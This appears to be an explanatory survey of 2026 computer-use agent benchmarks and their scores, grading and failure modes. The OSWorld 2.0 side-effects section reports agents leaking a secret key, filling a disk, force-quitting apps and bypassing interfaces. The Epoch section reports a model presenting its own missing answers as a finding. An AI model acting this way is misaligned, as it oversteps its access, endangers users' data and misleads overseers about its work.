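The judge is a model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, that reads the whole run and marks a weighted checklist. It also has reference information that the agent lacks, such as the expected size of the dip. A run passes only if it meets every item. On 60 runs, the judge's verdicts matched people's 93.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% for grading scripts written by a model. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the agents tested, so it sometimes judged its own runs.

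An agent scores zero if it bypasses the intended software. One agent got zero for writing a psychology experiment from a terminal instead of in the required editor, although the experiment was correct and OSWorld would have allowed that method.

### Results on ordinary and long tasks

Gemini 3 Flash passed 22.6% of CUA-World's ordinary test tasks when allowed up to 200 steps, with a partial score of 50.1%. Its success rate was modestly higher in general software (25.6%) than in specialised software (19.9%). Because both groups of tasks used the same harness and were written by the same method, this comparison is the closest any of these suites comes to a direct test of specialist difficulty. A small model that Aggarwal and colleagues trained on CUA-World had a proportionally larger drop, from 6.4% in general software to 2.2% in specialised software.

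The comparison probably understates the effect of knowledge, because the labels describe the program, not the task. For example, one task in a free word processor is to write a monitoring report for a clinical trial. The two groups may also differ in task length.

Crowded interfaces made little difference for large models. Gemini 3 Flash passed 25.3% of tasks in visually simple programs and 21.6% in the most complex ones. Familiarity with a particular program mattered more for the small model. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained it on a quarter or half of the applications, it gained 65% to 87% of the full benefit in those programs but only 22% to 27% in the others.

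CUA-World-Long has 200 harder tasks, one for each application, which often take a person more than 200 steps.

| Model | Success rate, 500 steps or $5 | Partial score | Success rate, 2,000 steps and no cost limit | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5% | 36.2% | 11.5% | 38.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 20.5% | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 33.9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 22.7% | 27.5% | 55.5% |

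GPT-5.4 ranked last under the first limit. It spent its $5 within about 100 steps, so that ranking reflects price as much as ability. It ranked first under the second limit. Without the $5 limit, it averaged 242 steps and $18 per task, while Gemini 3 Flash took about 1,300 steps and $16.

Agents also stopped too early. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 11.5% to 14.0% when it received feedback from a separate model on what was missing from its work.

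These scores are low partly because the tasks are long and partly because of how they were designed. An agent studied earlier failures in each program and designed a task around them. In the medical imaging program 3D Slicer, agents had scrolled endlessly through scans looking for the perfect image, and the new task exploits that weakness. People checked that all 200 tasks were meaningful and correctly set up, but not that every one could be completed. GPT-5.4's score of 27.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would succeed at typical long tasks in these programs.

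### DeskCraft's creative software

*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, June 2026) tests agents in free programs on Ubuntu, including the 3D program Blender and the video editor Kdenlive, alongside common applications. It has 386 standard tasks and 152 in which a simulated user adds or changes instructions. Scripts check the results.

The standard tasks have three levels: a single operation, two to four connected operations, and long jobs that need more than 50 steps. Agents could take up to 100 steps.

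| Model | All standard tasks | L2 | L3 | Interactive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.8% | 41.0% | 21.6% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.6% | 40.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |

The levels are roughly equal in size, which implies that Kimi-K2.6 passed about 39% of the L1 tasks, no more than at L2. This is probably partly because some specialist programs have more L1 tasks, while the common applications have more L2 and L3 tasks. Short tasks in unfamiliar software may therefore be about as hard as slightly longer tasks in familiar software.

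The long L3 tasks lean towards common applications, so specialist software is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop at that level. The step limit wasn't the cause either, at least for Kimi-K2.6. With a limit of 300 steps, it completed only 13 more tasks, none of them after step 200. It seems to have lost track of the work before it ran out of steps. But L3 tasks also involve several files and interrelated parts, so the design doesn't separate the effect of length from that of complexity.

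Success was also unreliable. On a sample of the standard tasks, Kimi-K2.6 passed 28.7% on a single attempt and 45.6% at least once in six attempts. In the interactive set, both models did worst when they had to ask for missing information, as agents had done in MobileWorld.

### OSWorld-Science and the limits of a good interface

*OSWorld-Science* (September 2026) has 146 tasks in fields such as chemistry, physics, medicine and statistics. Researchers with doctoral-level knowledge proposed some, and others were developed with an AI assistant from examples such as software tutorials. Most tasks have a limit of 100 steps, and agents may use a command line for 122 of the 146.

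Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73.7%, Claude Opus 5 57.9% and GPT-6 Astra 57.4%. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't comparable with the success rates in ProSoftArena or DeskCraft. Of about 1,500 runs by all the models, 26.3% earned full credit.

| Field | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | about 44% | about 39% | about 6% |
| Recordings of brain activity | 89% | 33% | 54% |

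In statistics, by contrast, scores ranged from about 66% to 97%, and the small GPT-5.6 Luna reached 88% for about six cents per task. Agents could write code for the statistics tasks, while many chemistry tasks involve reading and drawing molecules, so the gap could come from the subject, the visual work or both.

Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models produced no result in 60% to 78% of their runs, usually because they ran out of steps. The strongest models produced no result in at most 25% of theirs. As models get better at finishing, a larger share of their failures are finished work with the wrong content. Chemistry is a partial exception, because GPT models often saved an empty template there and ran out of steps before filling it in.

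Claude Opus 5 completed one chemistry task but failed another of similar length, so length can't explain the failure. In the first, it correctly copied 17 variants of a drug molecule from a paper into a table in 70 steps. In the second, it spent 68 steps reconstructing a single complex molecule and got the atoms and bonds right but their three-dimensional arrangement wrong. It checked the answer by converting it to another format and back, which reproduced the error. A chemist would more likely have compared the result with the original drawing.

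Letting an agent see more of its past screenshots may help with long runs. On 23 pathology tasks, Opus 5 scored 35.2% with only the latest screenshot and 57.0% with the last ten, and it needed fewer than half as many steps with ten. Each task was run only once per setting, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Twenty-five circuits in KiCad

Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* is a much smaller test, published in mid-2026. The company asked practising electrical engineers to write 25 tasks in KiCad, a free program for designing electronic circuits. Each task should take an engineer about 50 steps or fewer, and the agent was allowed 150. A script compares the components, values and connections in the agent's circuit with those in a correct design.

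Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed four of the 25 tasks. (One of the runs appears to have used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.) All four passes involved editing one component in an existing circuit, such as changing a capacitor's value. The agent failed all 16 tasks that required building a circuit from scratch.

Sonnet 4.5 scored 16% here, far below the 62.9% it had scored on OSWorld-Verified in October 2025. With 25 tasks, the interval around the 16% is wide, from about 6% to 35%, but even its upper end is far below the OSWorld-Verified score. Stronger models were available by mid-2026, so the result is weak evidence of how well the best agents of the time could do.

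The agent often opened the circuit-board editor instead of the schematic editor and then needed 25 to 70 turns to recover. It also placed components slowly and rarely connected them. Snorkel AI attributes 40% of the errors it recorded to planning, 22% to perception, 19% to navigation and 11% to gaps in engineering knowledge. The last figure may understate the role of knowledge, because classifying errors takes judgment and a poor plan for a circuit can come from not understanding circuits.

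Snorkel AI also repeated two unfinished runs with a limit of 500 steps, and both failed. This is weak evidence that the step limit didn't cause the failures. Task length could still be a cause, since building a circuit requires many more correct actions than changing one value.

### What 95.9% on BenchCAD means

GPT-6 Astra's score of 95.9% on BenchCAD looks like the opposite result, but that test has no graphical interface. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BenchCAD*, test whether models can describe mechanical parts in CadQuery, a Python library for computer-aided design. The benchmark has 17,900 parts in 106 families, such as gears, springs and drill bits, and four kinds of task:

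- write a program for a part shown from four sides
- edit an existing program to follow an instruction
- answer numerical questions about pictures of a part
- answer the same questions from the part's code

For the first two, the grader runs the program and measures how far the resulting solid overlaps with the correct one:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{volume inside both solids}}{\text{volume inside either solid}}$$

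An edit usually changes only a small part of the object, so an agent that did nothing could score a high overlap. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how much of the remaining gap the edit closes. If the original overlaps with the target by 0.80 and the edited version by 0.95, the score is (0.95 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 0.75.

A part can have a high overlap score and still be useless. If a model leaves out the 10 mm bolt hole in a plate 100 mm square and 10 mm thick, the overlap is still 0.992. The first task therefore has separate scores for fine features and for the operations used. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a combined score of only 0.318 on this task.

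OpenAI's September figures are far higher, at 95.9% for Astra, 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch post doesn't name the task or metric, so the rise since May can't be measured. The Claude figure also comes from a modified version of the test.

Astra's score is good evidence that it can reason about parts and write code for them, but not that it can operate SolidWorks. The 80-point gap between this score and the KiCad result doesn't show how much using a screen lowers scores, because the model, the field and the tasks all differ. Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on the same design tasks and found that scores were about 20 points higher with commands than with the screen.

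The two tests' results on editing also seem to conflict, mostly because the tests differ in what counts as an edit. According to a post by one of the developers of *BenchCAD* (2026), most real CAD work is editing, and models are weakest at it. In KiCad, simple edits were the only tasks the agent passed. Zhang and colleagues found that strong models could nearly always make simple changes to the code but had trouble with edits that combined several changes.

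Newer tests check whether a design would work. *CAD-bench* includes threaded parts that must fit together and gears that must turn. *CADEngBench* (2026) adds physical simulation and found that models struggled with functional edits and precise assembly. BenchCAD planned a second version in which agents use tools and revise their designs after seeing the results. By November 2026, *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) had cited an announcement of that version, which promises a test on "real engineering work".

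## 2026: workflows that take people hours

Tests in specialist applications suggest that length is the main obstacle for agents. If so, the effect should be clearest in work that takes a person an hour or more. XLANG Lab built OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, mostly from workflows that long. At launch, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of its 108 tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Other tests of long professional work rely less on the screen, and Epoch AI has tried agents on jobs from its own office.

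### The desktop, the websites and the messages

The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld, and 69.6% of the tasks take more than an hour. Two annotators timed each task. People who do such work for a living might be faster.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents still work on an Ubuntu desktop from screenshots, but many tasks now also use websites. The researchers host 31 of these sites themselves, including an email service, a bank, a team chat and portals for insurance claims and visa applications. The desktop also has more specialised software, such as the video editor Shotcut, the music notation program MuseScore and FreeCAD.

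Each task starts in a workspace with a history, which may include old messages, bank records and earlier reports whose names, dates and amounts agree with one another. The agent often has to find a fact that the instruction leaves out. An average task involves 2.44 applications or services, compared with 1.35 in the original.

In some tasks the agent can question a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, who knows only a fixed set of facts. In others, the harness sends an email or chat message partway through that changes what the agent should do. The researchers labelled every task with the difficulties it contains, and a task can have several labels.

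| Difficulty | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Several sources | 46 | Combine facts from different files or services |
| Precise layout or geometry | 45 | Rebuild a mechanical part from a drawing, for example |
| Unstated information | 43 | Recover a fact that the instruction doesn't give |
| Many items | 43 | Keep track of a long list, such as purchase orders |
| Conflicting information | 39 | Work out which of two contradictory updates applies |
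| Media editing | 30 | Edit images, video, sound or 3D models |
| Following a guide | 22 | Read instructions or a policy and apply them |
| Changes during the task | 10 | Notice a new message and revise the work |
| Moving interface | 6 | Click something that moves between screenshots |
| Asking the user | 6 | Request missing information instead of guessing |

Few tasks involve the simulated user or the mid-task messages, two of the benchmark's most distinctive features, so results for these groups are rough. On the six tasks that require asking the user, Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%.

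### Who wrote the tasks

A small group of annotators trained by the researchers wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned a field by watching YouTube tutorials, reading manuals and trying the software, then drafted tasks based on Reddit discussions, online guides and their own work experience. A second annotator checked each draft.

Three other sources of tasks each supplied only a small share of the final set. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to repeat at scale. Questionnaire respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions. A language model produced many ideas quickly, but they tended to involve unrealistic files or combine unrelated operations.

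The paper's introduction describes the tasks as real professional scenarios found through expert interviews and annotators' research. Given the 90% figure, far more of them came from the research than from the interviews. The input files are a strength of the benchmark, because the researchers collected or adapted most of them from real material. But someone who learned audio editing from tutorials may not know which mistakes a studio would reject. The KiCad tasks for Snorkel AI are much shorter but better sourced, because practising engineers wrote them.

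Research, education and creative production account for over 40% of the tasks. The rest cover engineering and computing, business and finance, administration, and personal services, including some everyday errands.

### How the grader gives credit

The grader checks the final state of the computer and its websites against a list of weighted checkpoints, averaging 27.25 per task. The agent can meet the checkpoints in any order, but must meet all of them for the task to count as complete under the binary measure.

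Programs award most of the points by checking files and application data. Judge models score criteria such as whether an edited picture looks right or an email suits the occasion. These criteria account for 11.5% of the total credit and at most half of the credit for any one task.

Before accepting a task, the researchers had a coding agent write tests for its grader, two people complete the whole task, and several AI agents attempt it. They looked for correct work that lost points and for loopholes. For example, a grader that checks only the stops on a "shortest walking route" would also accept a driving route.

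### An expense claim from start to finish

In one task, the agent must claim back the costs of a business trip through ExpenseFlow, an old-fashioned reimbursement portal. The company's guide to expense claims is already open on the screen.

1. The agent reads the guide for the account codes and the documents it has to upload.
2. It finds the receipts and electronic tickets in the user's email, and works out the right amounts from them.
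3. It compares these with the travel charges in the user's bank account.
4. The form asks for employee details that the instruction doesn't give. The agent has to find them in a claim the user submitted earlier.
5. A new email arrives during the work and changes what the user can claim, so the agent has to go back over its earlier decisions.
6. Some of the evidence doesn't match. The agent should ask the user about it before going on.
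7. It attaches the supporting documents, reviews the form and submits it.

Claude Opus 4.7 carried much of the evidence through this process but submitted the claim with some details of the daily allowance and the attachments wrong. An agent can read the rules, compare the bank charges and submit the form, yet still fill in a field incorrectly or omit a document. Any such error lowers the partial score by a fraction and reduces the binary score to zero.

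Little of this requires occupational training, since employees in every kind of job file their own expenses and the guide supplies the company's rules. The task is hard because the facts are scattered and one of them changes. Other tasks do need specialist skill. In one, agents had to reconstruct a support bracket in FreeCAD from an engineering drawing, and they produced a plausible-looking part with the wrong dimensions.

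### Results at launch

The researchers tested seven models on the June release, with up to 500 steps per task and each model at its highest tested reasoning setting. Some harness settings let a model issue several actions in one step.

| Model | Actions per step | Binary completion | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72 |
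| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2 |

Opus 4.8 had scored about 83% on OSWorld-Verified, so the drop is large. The order of the leading models is less certain, because with 108 tasks the 7.6-point difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 has a margin of error of about 10 points if the two results are independent.

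The agents seldom failed by doing nothing. Opus 4.8's two scores imply that it earned about 43% of the available credit on the tasks it didn't finish. More steps would not have helped GPT-5.5, whose completion rate stayed near 14% whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500. (That figure comes from a comparison of settings and differs slightly from the 13.0% in the main results.)

Completed tasks were also expensive. Opus 4.8 cost $72 per attempt and succeeded once in five attempts, so each completed task cost about $350. GPT-5.5 cost about $200 per completed task. An employer would also have to pay someone to check which attempts had succeeded.

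### Longer tasks and compounding errors

Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and every model scored zero on longer ones. The groups are small because they divide up only 108 tasks, so a zero doesn't mean that the agents can't do such tasks.

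A simple model shows why length could matter so much. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all $n$ steps right is

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would have a $0.99^{30}$, or 74%, chance of completing a 30-step task. Over 318 steps, the average for Opus 4.7 with one action per step, the chance would fall to 4%. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.8% would increase it to 53%. By this calculation, an improvement too small to notice in a short test could greatly change the results of a long one.

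Real steps aren't independent, though. An agent that misses a button can usually click again, so one bad step needn't ruin the task. But an agent that misreads an account code at the start will make a series of wrong entries, even if it carries out every later step perfectly. The number of steps also depends on the harness. GPT-5.5 averaged only 95 steps because it combined several actions in each. At 99% per step, the formula would predict a completion rate of 38%, nearly three times the actual 13%.

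The checkpoint scores are further evidence against independence. If Opus 4.8 had met each of 27 checkpoints independently with a 54.8% chance, it would have completed about one task in ten million, but it completed one in five. Some tasks are evidently much easier than others, and the checkpoints within a task tend to pass or fail together.

Still, the formula is partly right, because the agents rarely repaired their work. Recovering from and correcting errors made up less than 7% of any model's activity. In several cases an agent noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

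Length also can't explain the whole drop from the original OSWorld. On the tasks under 45 minutes, agents that had scored around 80% on the older test completed less than a quarter. These tasks are still much longer than the original's two-minute median, but they also contain the other difficulties in the table above. Among the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only one in nine was easy for the agents and four in nine were hard. (The percentages are exact ninths, so the group may be as small as nine tasks.) One example is booking travel while a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. A person closes it without thinking, but by the time the agent has seen the close button in a screenshot and decided to click it, the pop-up has moved.

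METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that success at software engineering tasks depends mainly on how long the tasks take people. The OSWorld 2.0 results only partly fit that pattern. Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, but they could still fail a short task if it needed quick reactions or a careful look at the result.

### Scripts and screen actions

OSWorld 2.0 is meant to test the use of graphical interfaces, but it lets agents choose their own methods. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and direct changes to files. Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on such methods and 37% on the graphical interface. These shares come from one run per model, so they show only tendencies. As in the original OSWorld, a high score doesn't necessarily show skill with an interface.

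In a purchase-order task, the agent has to enter approved purchases in a workbook while colleagues keep changing the budget and the list of permitted suppliers in the team chat. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying XML and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Opus 4.7 worked through the interface and kept the workbook's structure intact, but it missed one colleague's approval in Salesforce, the customer-records system. In another task, agents could succeed either by working through the interface or by editing the data directly.

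Neither style was clearly better overall. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7, but it did not complete more tasks. MiniMax M3, which often repeated itself without making progress, scored zero on 45%.

### Side effects

Some tasks have separate checks for harm the agent does along the way, which the original OSWorld largely ignored. One agent successfully uploaded a project to GitLab but also published a secret access key stored in one of the project's files. Another saw that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of disk space left but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing task, and the disk filled up.

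The researchers also read all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 for signs that the agents had forced their way past obstacles. In about 33% of tasks the agent bypassed the interface a user would see, and in about 14% it extracted hidden data from an application. One agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored the warnings about recovering documents.

These percentages don't measure harm, because they include both reading a page's internal data, which may hurt nobody, and publishing an access key, which could be disastrous. Both can be missing from the final score, but an employer would want to know about them before giving an agent access to company accounts.

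Later models may be more careful. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of an internal set of computer-use tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and it doesn't measure how often Astra would cause side effects in OSWorld 2.0.

### Why Claude Opus 5 has two scores

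XLANG Lab dates each release of the benchmark because it keeps correcting the tasks. In September 2026, two companies published results on the August release that gave different partial scores for Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Model | Partial score | Binary completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline subset, version of 8 August | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | – |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | – |
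| August release with later fixes | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% |

The first three results come from OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and cover only the tasks that work without internet access. The benchmark's developers produced the Opus 5 figure under the official settings.

The other three are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic used the August release with XLANG Lab's later corrections. It also fixed the setup and grading of some tasks and reported those fixes to the developers. The judge model was Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was used at launch. Each score is an average of five runs.

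The 5.2-point gap for Opus 5 could come from the choice of tasks, the corrections, the judge or chance, and the two results don't show which. OpenAI's footnote describes Anthropic's version as having "modified tasks and modified grading". Repairing broken tasks is legitimate, but a company studying its own model's failures is more likely to find faults that lowered the model's score than faults that raised it.

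The scores of 77.9% for Fable 5.1 and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra therefore can't be used to rank the models, because they come from different versions of the test. Each model beat Opus 5 by about 2.5 points on its own version, which suggests that they are close. OpenAI reports the best score at any reasoning setting, which favours Astra, and Fable 5.1 received zero whenever its safety filters interrupted a task, which lowers its score.

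Binary completion has risen from 20.6% in June to 41.7% for Fable 5.1, although corrections to the tasks may account for part of the increase. Opus 5 scored 39.6%, down from 44.3% in August, and Anthropic warns that its new results aren't directly comparable with those from earlier releases. Speed has also improved. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on the offline subset, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

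### Partial and binary scores on the same work

OpenAI's table gives partial-credit scores for OSWorld 2.0, while Epoch AI's chart shows binary completion. A reader who compares a figure from one with a figure from the other could conclude that a model had improved by 30 points or more when only the metric had changed.

The difference can be even larger in other fields. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 on 1,235 tasks from the Legal Agent Benchmark, in which an agent receives a short request from a law firm's partner and a collection of documents. A typical task has 56 criteria. Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria on average, but it met all of them in only 19.1% of the tasks. These results suggest that a lawyer could start from the agent's draft but would have to correct something in about four out of five tasks.

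OSWorld 2.0's partial scores need similarly careful interpretation, because the checkpoints aren't equally hard. In the expense claim, copying an amount from a receipt may earn as much credit as noticing that the email has changed the rules, so a partial score of 78% doesn't necessarily mean the agent did 78% of the work.

### Personal tasks and professional ones

MyPCBench shows that a harder test needn't be a professional one. Its tasks take place on a computer full of one person's files and accounts, so the agent has to understand that person's life rather than an occupation. The tasks are considerably shorter than OSWorld 2.0's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 45.8 steps per task on MyPCBench and 253 on OSWorld 2.0, more than five times as many. *OSWorld 2.0* compares the 45.8 with the 318 steps of the stronger Opus 4.7, but comparing the same model on both benchmarks is fairer.

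Agents' Last Exam consists of long tasks from professional fields and lets agents use shell commands, code, web access and APIs alongside graphical software. In September, OpenAI reported scores of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its results table doesn't show whether these scores include partial credit or are pass/fail.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor and cost less than a third as much to run, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). If OpenAI measured the gain from the September figure, the new score is about 64.5%. OpenAI also reported a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2, but the Fable 5.2 result excludes nine tasks on which a different model took over.

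These gains are good evidence of progress on professional work, but much weaker evidence that agents are getting better at operating graphical software, which is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks. If the scored tasks have the same mix and equal weight, an agent could fail all the graphical tasks and still score 66%.

Office work remains hard for agents even without a graphical interface. AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, places an agent in a simulated firm where it works only through the APIs of 47 business applications. Given one instruction, the agent must find the right commands, follow several layers of company policy and ignore deliberate distractions. It passes only if every required change is correct. GPT-6 Astra passed 41.4% of the tasks in September, Fable 5.1 31.4% and Opus 5 26.9%. Since the agents didn't have to click anything, most of those failures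 must have come from choosing the wrong commands, misapplying a policy or losing track of the work.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office in November 2026. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

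Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that a round in October had tested six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each task had a rubric of the criteria Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task to the model.

The leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count this as failure because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes, and somebody would first have had to find the mistakes. They also caution that meeting 65% of the items doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier ones.

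One failure involved judgement more than execution. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

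The trial is closer to a job than most benchmarks are, because its tasks are real and the people who set the standard know what they need from the work. But it covers a single research organisation, so its results are weak evidence about work in a hospital or an accounts department. The October sample had only 11 tasks, which weren't a random sample of anyone's working week. For a model that passes none of them, the Wilson interval for the true success rate extends to about 26%. The standard is also demanding, because organisations often send even a competent employee's first draft back for changes.

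The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a trial drops the tasks models can already do well, its results will keep showing failures on the rest, even as agents take over more of the office's work.
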